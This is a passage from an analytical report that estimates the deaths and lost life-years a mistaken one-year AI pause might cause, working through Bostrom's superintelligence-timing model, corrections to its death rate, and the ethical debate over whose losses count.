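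Golden Rice is a case where uptake matters most. In 2000, scientists announced the rice, genetically modified to provide vitamin A, but by 2014 no country had approved it for farmers. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay. An earlier study by Stein and colleagues (2006) estimated that the rice could prevent between 9% and 59% of the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India, depending largely on how much of it people would eat and how much of the vitamin their bodies would absorb. That range alone could change the estimated loss by a factor of nearly seven.

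Critics also dispute the starting date. The first version contained little of the nutrient, and breeders later struggled to produce varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice. If the crop wasn't ready, regulators caused only part of the delay. An estimate of the delay caused by an AI pause can be wrong in the same way if it includes years that developers would have needed anyway.

COVID-19 vaccines are the usual example of how much speed can achieve. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to data from 185 countries, then ran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year, or 19.8 million including deaths that official counts had missed. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) used lower estimates of how deadly the infection was and found that vaccines prevented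 about 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ almost eightfold, even though billions of people had already taken the vaccines and trials had measured their effectiveness.

Both studies compare vaccination with no vaccination, so neither shows how much harm a one-year delay would have done. Conditions were also unusually favorable for getting a vaccine out quickly. The virus was spreading so widely that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within months, 162 of them in the placebo group. Governments had ordered doses before the results came in. An Alzheimer's drug would have neither advantage. The vaccines do support Amodei's argument that a highly effective product can reach patients quickly, provided that its effect on the disease also becomes clear quickly.

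### Putting a price on the deaths

An analyst can compare these deaths with lost output by multiplying the number of deaths by the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. The table uses the round figure of $10 million from earlier and two alternatives.

| Value per death | Low (1,100 deaths) | Middle (12,000) | High (130,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
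| $10 million | $11 billion | $120 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| $2.5 million (ten years of life at $250,000 each) | $2.7 billion | $30 billion | $320 billion |
| $1.7 million (the $10 million scaled to average world income) | $1.8 billion | $20 billion | $220 billion |

The second row reflects that most lung cancer patients are old. A 2020 model by Hall, Jones and Klenow gives a similar value. According to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the model used an early estimate that COVID-19 would kill 0.44% of the population and found that society should give up about 28% of a year's consumption to prevent those deaths. That is about 64 years of average consumption per death, or $2.5 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year.

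The third row scales the value in proportion to income, because poorer people can pay less to avoid a risk. Economists often do this when they study a single country. In a worldwide estimate, scaling by income makes a death in Nigeria count for much less than one in Norway, which many people find unacceptable. An analyst who uses the same value everywhere avoids this, but should then count a dollar of lost income as worth more to a poor person.

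Other diseases kill about 30 times as many people as lung cancer. If the same middle values applied to all diseases, a one-year pause would lead to roughly 380,000 more deaths, a loss of $3.8 trillion at $10 million per life or about $650 billion at the income-adjusted value. This is a very rough extrapolation, since treatments for malaria and heart disease already exist and many people die because they can't get them. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could halt aging, which would make the total far larger.

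Most of this value is separate from lost growth, because output statistics don't measure what being alive is worth to a person. The exception is the wages that patients would have earned, which an analyst should subtract if the growth estimate already includes them.

### Knowledge with no obvious use

A proof in number theory or a measurement of a distant galaxy has no patients to count and usually no market price. Researchers publish such results for free, so nobody can observe what people would pay for them. Survey respondents could give a figure, but few people have a considered view of what a theorem is worth to them.

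Research spending provides a partial estimate of what a delay would cost. Suppose governments spend $2 billion a year on pure mathematics, and new AI models would double what mathematicians discover. A one-year pause would forgo discoveries that would have cost $2 billion to make without the models. But this figure measures the cost of producing the discoveries, and their value may be much higher or lower. If AI made theorems a hundred times cheaper, this method would still value the lost theorems at the old price, even though society might never have bought so many at that price.

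Later uses are even harder to predict. Amodei mentions that scientists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Anyone estimating the value of the first discovery in 1990 would have put it close to zero. Delaying that discovery by a year might have done no harm, since it then went unused for decades, whereas the same delay to the later insight would have held back gene therapies by about a year. Nobody could have known at the time which of the two discoveries was urgent.

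An analyst can leave such knowledge out of the total and list it separately as a loss without a price. Estimates of economic growth and medical progress will already include much of its practical value, so adding a sum for science would count that part twice. The rest is the value of understanding something a year sooner, and economists have no agreed way to put that in dollars.

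## Counting deaths from ageing during the delay

A treatment that slowed or reversed ageing would prevent deaths from most diseases of old age, so delaying it could be the greatest harm of a mistaken pause. Anyone who died shortly before it arrived would miss decades or even centuries of life.

Estimates of this loss start from the number of people who die. Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence uses 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Official statistics are similar. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* by Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), which they update with United Nations data, gives a total of 63 million for 2025, out of about 8.2 billion people. *All countries*, a table from France's institute for population studies (INED), projects 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in 2026, or about 64 million.

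A one-year pause causes only the deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented, so it would be wrong to attribute these 62 million deaths to it. Suppose that without a pause, AI would lead to a treatment for aging in 2040, and that a pause in 2027 delays it to 2041. People who die in 2027 would die either way, so the pause doesn't harm them. It harms the people who die in 2040, because they would otherwise have had the treatment. If AI would not have produced a treatment by then, the pause harms none of them. An analyst therefore has to multiply the number of deaths by the chance that AI would have prevented them by that date.

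The analyst should also use the number of deaths in the year when the treatment would have arrived. Ritchie and Mathieu expect yearly deaths to keep rising for decades as the population ages. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17% in 1995.

Not all of these deaths come from ageing. According to World Health Organization estimates in *Public health round-up*, noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia caused 74% of deaths in 2023, which would be about 46 million of the 62 million. This is only a rough guide to deaths from ageing, because it includes some young people with cancer and leaves out old people who die of infections that a younger person would have survived.

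### Counting years of life instead of deaths

A death count gives the same weight to someone who loses two years of life as to someone who loses centuries. Bostrom instead estimates how many more years people alive today can expect to live. He puts the average at 40 years without superintelligence, which he gets by rounding the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30).

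Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lead to new medicine that restores everyone to youthful health. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05–0.08% chance of dying each year. If that chance stayed at about 0.07% for life, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. The two ends of the range give 2,000 and 1,250 years. Bostrom considers 1,400 conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but he told readers on a forum that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily for illustration.

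In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

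These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. To study a delay, Bostrom calculates the years of life that people can expect if the launch happens after t years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. The death rate after a successful launch, m₁, is 1/1,400. The risk that an immediate launch would kill everyone is p₀, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.

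The formula's first term is the time people live while they wait. The second term is the share of people still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best launch date is the one that makes E(t) as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the expression in square brackets is 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, so people should wait about eight months. If the expression is 1 or less, they should launch immediately.

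### What makes waiting worthwhile

The best waiting time depends on how fast safety improves, though faster progress doesn't always justify a longer wait. At an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that people should launch immediately if researchers cut the risk by only 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. They should wait 9.4 years if progress is 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it is 90%, because by then researchers have done most of the work. (One entry in his table is a misprint, as a reader discovered. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

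He then adds discounting, quality of life and utility curvature one after another. The table shows his results for safety progress of 10% a year.

| Model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
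| Utility curvature of 0.26 added | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors a longer wait because it greatly reduces the weight of most of the 1,400 years, which lie in the distant future, but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying soon. Bostrom points out that the effect reverses if life after the launch is much better than life today, because an impatient person then dislikes waiting for it.

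A higher quality of life favors an earlier launch, but only up to a point. In the version with a 3% discount rate, no prize is large enough to justify an immediate launch if the risk exceeds

(m₀ + 0.03) / (m₀ + 0.03 + r).

If safety progress is 10% a year, this limit is about 34%. Above it, a year of research raises the chance of reaching the better world by more than the year's deaths and discounting reduce that world's value.

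Utility curvature matters because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. Economists use much higher values for income, from 1 to 3. If future years are not discounted, a curvature of 0.26 makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, rather than 35 times. People then have less to gain from a risky launch, so they should wait longer.

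### Setting the AI risk to zero

Bostrom doesn't estimate the cost of a mistaken pause, but his formula can be adapted to do so. If the danger was never real, p₀ is zero, and a delay of D years costs each person

(1/m₁ − 1/m₀) × (1 − e^(−m₀D)).

The first bracket is the 1,360 years that superintelligence adds. The second is the share of people who die during the delay. For a one-year delay, the result is

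1,360 × 0.0247 = 33.6 years of life per person.

The loss of 33.6 years is an average across everyone in the model. About 2.5% of people die during the delay and lose roughly 1,400 years each, while everyone else still gets the treatment.

With a discount rate of 3%, 1,400 years of expected life count as 32.6 years and 40 years count as 18.2, so superintelligence adds only 14.4 discounted years. A year's delay reduces this gain by 5.35%, because some people die and the rest receive the gain later. The loss is

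14.4 × 0.0535 = 0.77 discounted years per person.

Discounting therefore makes the loss more than 40 times smaller. The loss would be 1.5 years at Bostrom's low discount rate of 1.5% and 0.46 years at his high rate of 5%.

These rates should represent only a preference for having good things sooner. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, explains that one of the main reasons for discounting is that people may die before they can enjoy a later benefit. The formula already includes that risk through m₀, so including it in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

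If superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, it adds 20 years instead of 1,360. A one-year delay then means a loss of 20 × 0.0247, or 0.49 undiscounted years. The loss is almost 70 times larger if the treatment adds 1,360 years.

Better quality of life can add more to the discounted loss than longer life does. If life after the launch is twice as good, the loss at a 3% discount rate rises from 0.77 to 2.5 quality-adjusted life-years. But lives would improve partly because people were richer, and an estimate of lost growth already includes that gain. An analyst who adds the two estimates should count the improvement in quality in only one of them.

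Under Bostrom's method, curvature has no effect on these losses, because he applies it to the average person's expected life, which involves no gamble when there is no risk of catastrophe. But the people who die during a delay lose everything while the others lose nothing, so an analyst might reasonably apply curvature to each person separately. With a curvature of 0.26, each death would then count as a loss of 14 present-day lifetimes of 40 years each, about 60% less than the 35 lifetimes counted without curvature.

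Like Jones's thresholds, the 97% threshold is little help in judging a short pause. A one-year pause that eliminated the risk would raise life expectancy if that risk was above 2.4% (33.6/1,400), which is almost exactly the chance of dying during the year. People lose the same 1,400 years whether they die while waiting or in a failed launch, so this threshold would barely change if they stood to gain 700 years or 3,000.

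### Correcting the death rate

The 33.6-year figure depends on a constant annual death rate of 2.5%, which is much too high. At that rate, about 200 million of today's 8.2 billion people would die within a year, more than three times the actual number.

The error comes from assuming that the risk of dying is the same at every age. If it were, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years would mean a yearly death rate of 1/40. But most people's risk is very low for decades and then climbs steeply, so far fewer than 1 in 40 die in the first year, even though they have about 40 years left on average. Economists call this constant-rate assumption the "perpetual youth" model, from a 1985 paper by Olivier Blanchard. It keeps the mathematics simple, but *The Paradox of Doom* acknowledges that it isn't fully realistic.

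The actual rate is 62 million out of 8.2 billion, or 0.756%. People who die during a one-year delay lose 1,400 years each. People who survive it lose nothing, and they even come out a year ahead, because they live through the year of waiting and then receive the same 1,400 years. The average loss is therefore

0.00756 × 1,400 − 1 = 9.6 years of life per person.

With INED's slightly higher death rate, the loss would be 9.8. The same method gives 33.6 with Bostrom's rate of 2.5%, so correcting the death rate alone removes more than 70% of the loss.

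The method fails when superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. If the risk of death is constant, a remaining life expectancy of 60 years implies a death rate of 1.7% after the launch. That is higher than the actual rate today, so superintelligence would appear to increase deaths. A simpler approach is to multiply the actual death rate by the 20 years that each person who dies would have gained, which gives 0.15 years.

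| Cost of a one-year delay, per person | Death rate of 2.5% | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years left, no discounting | 33.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 1,400 years left, 3% discount rate | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Same, with life twice as good | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 years left, no discounting | 0.49 | 0.15 |

A loss of 9.6 years for each of 8.2 billion people comes to about 79 billion years of life, and a loss of 0.15 years each comes to about 1.2 billion.

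The error shrinks for longer delays because today's population dies at a higher rate as it ages. At the constant rate, 53% of people would die during a 30-year delay. If yearly deaths instead rose steadily from 62 million to 90 million, about 2.3 billion people would die, or 28% of today's population. The 28% is slightly too high because some of those who died would be children born during the delay.

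Many of those who die during the delay are old. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would make them young again, so an 85-year-old who dies loses as much as a child does. If the treatment only slowed further ageing, the 85-year-old would have gained far less from it, and an analyst would need to estimate the gain separately for each age group.

### How likely AI was to end aging

All of these losses depend on superintelligence succeeding in extending life. An analyst who thinks success has a 10% probability should reduce the 9.6 years to 0.96. This probability is separate from the risk of catastrophe, because a safe AI could still fail to stop ageing or succeed only decades later.

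The probability that the pause delayed a treatment for ageing also depends on why the alarm was false. If AI progress would have slowed down anyway, so that the feared runaway acceleration never came, a treatment was probably not close either, and the pause did little harm. If the acceleration would have come but been harmless, the pause held back the systems most likely to produce a treatment.

Suppose 70% of false alarms are of the slow kind, with a 5% chance that AI would have ended aging by the date in question, and 30% are of the fast kind, with a 60% chance. The average probability is

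0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%.

An analyst who used the 60% for every false alarm would overstate the loss nearly threefold.

Bostrom also treats the launch as the moment when death rates fall for everyone. As with any drug, slow trials don't reduce the number of deaths a delay causes, but unequal access does. A reader asked what would happen if only billionaires received the treatment. If 3,000 billionaires gained 1,360 years each and nobody else gained any, average life expectancy worldwide would rise by about four hours.

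The formula for single diseases also works here, with the probability of success replacing the share of progress owed to frontier AI.

A death rate of 1/1,400 would still leave about 6 million deaths a year, so Bostrom's treatment would prevent roughly 90% of them. If it reached half the population and had a 20% probability of success, and a one-year pause delayed it by 0.44 years, as in Gan's scenario, the result would be

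62 million × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.44 ≈ 2.5 million deaths.

That is about 4% of the raw count. With a 1% probability of success, the estimate would be about 120,000 deaths. Someone who thinks success is 90% likely, expects everyone to get the treatment and assumes a full year's delay would estimate 50 million.

The number of years lost also depends on how many years the treatment would add to each life. The 2.5 million people lose about 3.4 billion years of life in total if each would have gained 1,400 years, and about 49 million if each would have gained 20.

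These deaths overlap with the 380,000 in the rough estimate for all diseases, because a person who dies of heart disease can appear in both counts. The two estimates are better treated as alternatives. If there is a 20% chance that AI would have ended aging and an 80% chance that it would only have improved ordinary treatments, the expected total is 2.5 million plus 80% of 380,000, or about 2.8 million deaths.

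### If a treatment comes without frontier AI

Researchers might also find a treatment for ageing without frontier AI. Bostrom thinks it could come from ordinary medical research or specialized AI, especially if general AI is still several decades away.

Such a treatment would greatly reduce people's risk of dying from ageing while they wait. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. If they then wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, they face five years of risk at today's level and 45 years at a tenth of it, equivalent to 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 years at today's level.

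If the actual death rate fell by 90%, the loss from a mistaken pause would almost disappear. The rate would be 0.076% a year, close to the 0.071% that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so the loss from a one-year delay would be 0.00076 × 1,400 − 1, or about 0.06 years of life per person, compared with 9.6 today. People would still have to wait for any other improvements in their lives.

The number of deaths from ageing that a pause causes depends on which treatment would arrive first. Suppose a one-year pause delays AI's treatment from 2040 to 2041. If other researchers would have an equally good treatment by 2040, the pause causes no deaths from ageing. If theirs would arrive in 2045, it would be too late for the people who die in 2040, so the pause causes as many deaths as if no other treatment were coming. The 2045 treatment would reduce the deaths caused by a permanent ban, because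 only people who die between 2040 and 2045 would miss out.

An analyst can account for the possibility that another treatment would have arrived first by multiplying the loss by the chance that none would have. If that chance is 70%, the estimate falls from 2.5 million deaths to about 1.7 million. Another reader criticized Bostrom for saying that such a treatment could greatly change the best launch date without estimating how likely the treatment is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

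Readers also suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it worked, some people who died during a delay would lose little. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current preservation methods are good enough, but very few people use them. If doctors preserved 1% of those who died and could later revive half of them, the loss would fall by only 0.5%.

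### When the model favors a pause

Bostrom favors moving quickly until AGI is ready, but when the risk is real, he often finds it best to pause briefly before releasing it. The mathematician Haggstrom is therefore only partly right to describe Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible.

A pause at that stage is more useful because researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. Safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The table shows the best pause in this scenario, with a 3% discount rate.

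| Initial risk | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

Each pause ends exactly when safety progress slows down. A simple calculation without discounting shows why. If the initial risk is 5%, research during the first 3.6 months lowers it to about 3.5%, which saves 1.5% of 1,400 years, or 21 years of life per person. At the model's death rate of 2.5%, waiting that long loses about 10 years, so the pause is worthwhile. Another year of research would lower the risk to 2.6% and save 12 more years, but lose about 34.

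Using the actual death rate changes the result. An extra year of waiting then loses only about 9.6 years of life and saves 12, so people should keep waiting. The basic formula is just as sensitive to the death rate. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, its best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years when the death rate is 0.76%, or somewhat less after accounting for an aging population. The model overstates how many people die while waiting, so it makes pauses look worse than they are, whether or not the danger is real.

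Bostrom also considers what developers should do if they don't know how dangerous their system is. They start by giving equal probability to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%, then run safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In the scenario above, if the true risk is only 1%, they should still wait 1.4 years on average, though they would have launched immediately if they had known the risk. This case is close to a false alarm. Waiting is the right decision given what the developers know, but at the actual death rate it means losing about 13 years of life per person.

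A halt to training today would come before the stage when Bostrom finds pauses most useful. When he lets people choose both how fast to develop AGI and how long to pause afterwards, they often do best by speeding up first. In one case, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is to develop it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

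Bostrom stresses that these results don't support any particular policy on their own, because they cover only people alive today and nobody fully controls the timing. He also warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it could help. A mistaken pause might therefore lead to deaths in a later emergency, and the calculations above don't include them.

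## How the choice of whose losses count changes the total

Two analysts who agree on how many people would die during a mistaken pause can still reach totals that differ more than a hundredfold, because they disagree about whose losses count and how to add them up. People who consider delay very harmful usually start from the person-affecting view, which leaves out people who may never exist.

### The case for treating delay as a grave cost

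Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas people who refuse to build superintelligence still die of age and disease. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. If the operation was safe all along, waiting added a risk of death without any benefit.

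In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) writes that if AI arrived a decade late, nearly a billion people would die whom faster medical progress might have saved. Only about 650 million people die in a decade, so that figure is too high even if AI would have prevented every death.

Barnett would still accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments make sense if every death counts the same. Ten percentage points of 8.2 billion people is 820 million expected deaths, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. One percentage point is 82 million, far fewer than the 650 million who would die over ten years.

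### Is a delayed rescue a harm?

After Bostrom published his paper in February 2026, readers on LessWrong argued about whether a government that delays a cure harms the patients who die or merely fails to help them. One supporter of the paper said that a cancer patient who dies because somebody blocked the cure has been harmed, whatever other people call it. A critic replied that patients can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure.

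The supporter answered that a retiring scientist only stops contributing, whereas a government that bans research is like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The critic didn't think force was the important difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force. A government that forced a scientist to retire would wrong the scientist, but not future patients, who never had a right to the scientist's work.

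Both accepted that the deaths matter but disagreed about who is responsible for them, which affects how strong the case for a pause has to be. People usually demand better reasons for a policy that does harm than for one that fails to prevent it. An estimator can represent this by giving extra weight to deaths that a policy causes. If those deaths count double, anyone who regards delay as doing harm should double the part of the total that comes from deaths. If deaths make up most of the total, the probability of disaster that justifies a pause also nearly doubles. On the supporter's reasoning, the extra weight would apply to a government ban but not to a company that chooses to stop, since the company resembles the retiring scientist.

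### People care about more than their own lifespans

Another reader, Jan Kulveit, objected that a sum of life-years leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit compared the method to scheduling a patient's operation without asking the patient.

Bostrom agreed that people care about their relatives, humanity's survival and understanding the world. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want AI sooner for her sake. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, which he may never write. On understanding the world, he replied that most people already can't explain the devices they use, and that AI could help them understand more.

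These preferences change the total loss in different directions when a pause is mistaken. The grandchildren were never in danger, so the grandmother didn't need to wait for their sake, but they still grieve if she dies waiting. Concern for relatives therefore raises the total. A preference for slower change lowers it, and so does a dislike of very long lives. One reader pointed out that many religious and traditionally minded people find biological immortality repellent. If a quarter of those who die during the delay would have refused the treatment, the loss of life from the pause falls by a quarter.

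The wish for humanity to survive affects how long a pause people would be willing to risk, though it doesn't reduce the losses if the pause turns out to be a mistake. One reader changed Bostrom's model so that people would give up 10% of their 1,400-year life expectancy, or 140 years each, for the sake of future generations. If there was never any danger, they would lose that much from a delay of a little over four years at the model's death rate of 2.5%, or about 15 years at the actual death rate. Even people with a modest concern for future generations might therefore accept a long pause, knowing that it could prove unnecessary.

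### Whose interests governments count

One critic said that governments put enormous weight on people not yet conceived. Climate policies extend decades ahead, and nuclear waste plans cover hundreds of years. The critic added that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend far more on services for today's population than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave debts to the next generation. A supporter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about extinction in the most straightforward way did not judge it uniquely bad. This evidence makes it doubtful that the weight given to future people is enormous. The critic accepted that future people don't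 count equally, but said that Bostrom's paper makes the much stronger assumption that extinction doesn't matter as long as everyone alive today is happy for the rest of their lives.

Bostrom also remarked that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries, which could change an estimate much more. About 3 million of the 62 million people who die each year are American, so a US agency that counted only Americans would estimate about a twentieth of the worldwide loss. Bostrom's models leave out future generations, but they count everyone alive, which is far more people than national policy ordinarily considers.

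### Häggström's criticism

In his paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today and says he leaves the impersonal view for later. Olle Häggström finds this uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Häggström calls the statement about leaving the impersonal view for later a "deniability clause", because he thinks it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as just the result of a calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

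On the forum, Bostrom said that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

Häggström also objects that the paper ignores what people want. He expects the average person to refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI catastrophe. Taken literally, such answers would make the longer life worth little more than an ordinary one. Someone with 40 years left who would accept at most a 1% risk of death to get the longer life values it at 40 / 0.99, or 40.4 ordinary years. The gain is only 0.4 years, compared with 1,360 in Bostrom's simplest model. If they would accept a risk of up to 20%, the gain is 10 years.

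But people might refuse the gamble because they dislike gambling with their lives, or because the thought of everyone dying horrifies them. Neither reason shows how much they would want a safe treatment, which is what they have missed after a false alarm. A better survey would ask how much money or comfort people would give up to get such a treatment a year earlier.

Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom told a reader with a similar concern that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. A pause also raises a consent problem, because it binds people who would rather not wait, including some who will die before it ends. Whether they need to agree depends partly on whether delaying a rescue counts as harming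 them.

### When a few long lives outweigh many ordinary ones

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of extinction in his models can also stand for the share of people who die at launch. One reader used this to construct a disturbing case. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise slightly, because

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

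compared with 40 without the launch. The reader expected nearly everyone to find this deal horrifying.

Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows which choices raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The same arithmetic also increases the estimated loss from a mistaken pause. If 62 million people miss out on 1,400 years each, they lose about 87 billion years. Adding up life-years therefore implies that a one-year delay is as bad as killing 2.2 billion people in a world without the treatment, where each had 40 years left to live. Anyone who finds this absurd has to change the method, for example by counting lives instead of years or by giving less weight to the later centuries of a long life.

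### Sixty-two million deaths, counted four ways

The table shows four ways of counting the 62 million deaths during a one-year delay, assuming that everyone who dies would otherwise have received the treatment. To make the counts comparable, the first row values each death at $10 million and the others value each lost year of life at $250,000. Both are American values applied to the whole world.

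| Way of counting | Loss per death | Total loss | Value in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per death | 1 life | 62 million lives | $620 trillion |
| Ordinary remaining years | 20 years | 1.2 billion years | $310 trillion |
| Lives of 1,400 years | 1,400 years | 87 billion years | $21,700 trillion |
| Only years before age seventy | 12.5 years on average | 0.8 billion years | $190 trillion |

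The second row assumes 20 remaining years because Bostrom's figure of 40 is the average for everyone alive, and people who die in a given year are mostly much older. The last row assumes that half of these people die after seventy and that the other half die an average of 25 years before that age.

The highest total is about 110 times the lowest. All four are far too high as forecasts. Earlier in this report, the estimate fell from 62 million deaths to 2.5 million after allowing for possible failure, limited access and catching up after the pause. Using a lower number of deaths shrinks every row but leaves the first three in the same proportion to each other. The last row would shrink more, because a treatment for aging would mostly save people over seventy.

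An analyst who gives every death equal weight doesn't need to guess whether the treatment would add 20 years of life or 1,400. But the analyst then counts a treatment that postpones each death by a month the same as one that postpones it by centuries. Equal weighting works better for road accidents, where survivors can usually expect an ordinary remaining lifespan.

Discounting removes most of the disagreement about very long lives. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count as 32.6 years and 20 years count as 12.5, so the third row is 2.6 times the second instead of 70 times.

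### Is a life full at seventy?

The last row of the table reflects what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. The related idea of "fair innings" in medical ethics concerns fairness between people. If 500 became the normal lifespan, someone who died at 100 would have missed a fair share of life according to fair innings, but would have lost little on the full-cup view.

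Under the full-cup view, even people past seventy can lose something from a delay. If AI would have made their lives healthier or more enjoyable, they go without that improvement while they wait.

Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. A treatment that restored youth would remove many of these. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

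The study is good evidence that people value life after 80, even in poor health, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value an eighth century of life. The curvature in Bostrom's later models is a compromise between the full-cup view and counting every year equally.

### Priority for the worst off

Some ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this makes delay worse, because people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from AI and are the least able to wait for it.

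The effect is smaller than it may seem. Suppose an analyst gives people in the worse-off half of humanity twice the weight of people in the better-off half, and that 70% of the deaths during a delay occur in the worse-off half. If the average person is to count as one, the weights are 4/3 and 2/3, and the loss changes by a factor of

0.7 × 4/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1.13.

The cost rises by 13%. If rich people would have received most of the treatment, so that only 30% of the preventable deaths were in the worse-off half, the cost would fall by 13%.

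Who counts as worse off can also depend on whether we look at the years people have left or the years they have lived. If people with few years left count as worse off, the old get more weight, and the total loss from a delay rises because most of those who die are old. If people who have lived the fewest years so far count as worse off, the young get more weight and the total falls.

Bostrom argues against counting only the years already lived. He imagines two patients, aged 10 and 20, and a single dose of a drug. Either patient would live to 50 with the drug and die at 30 without it. It seems wrong to him that the younger patient should have a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far. Comparing total lifespans avoids this, because both patients would die at the same age without the drug.

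In rich countries, this measure gives somewhat more weight to older people. People around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans there, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer. In poor countries the result is less clear, because many children die in infancy.

### Lives that may never exist

On a person-affecting view, the loss from a long pause is limited, because a further year of delay adds almost nothing once everyone alive today has died. People born later hardly count, since few of them would exist both with and without a pause. Large decisions change which sperm fertilizes which egg, as *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains, so a pause would soon lead to different people being born. On an impersonal view, their lives do count, and the loss keeps growing.

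Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity forgoes by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each person lived about a century, each century of delay would forgo 10²³ potential lives, or 10²¹ per year and more than 10¹³ per second.

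The number is far higher if computers could run human minds. Bostrom assumes that technology built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once,

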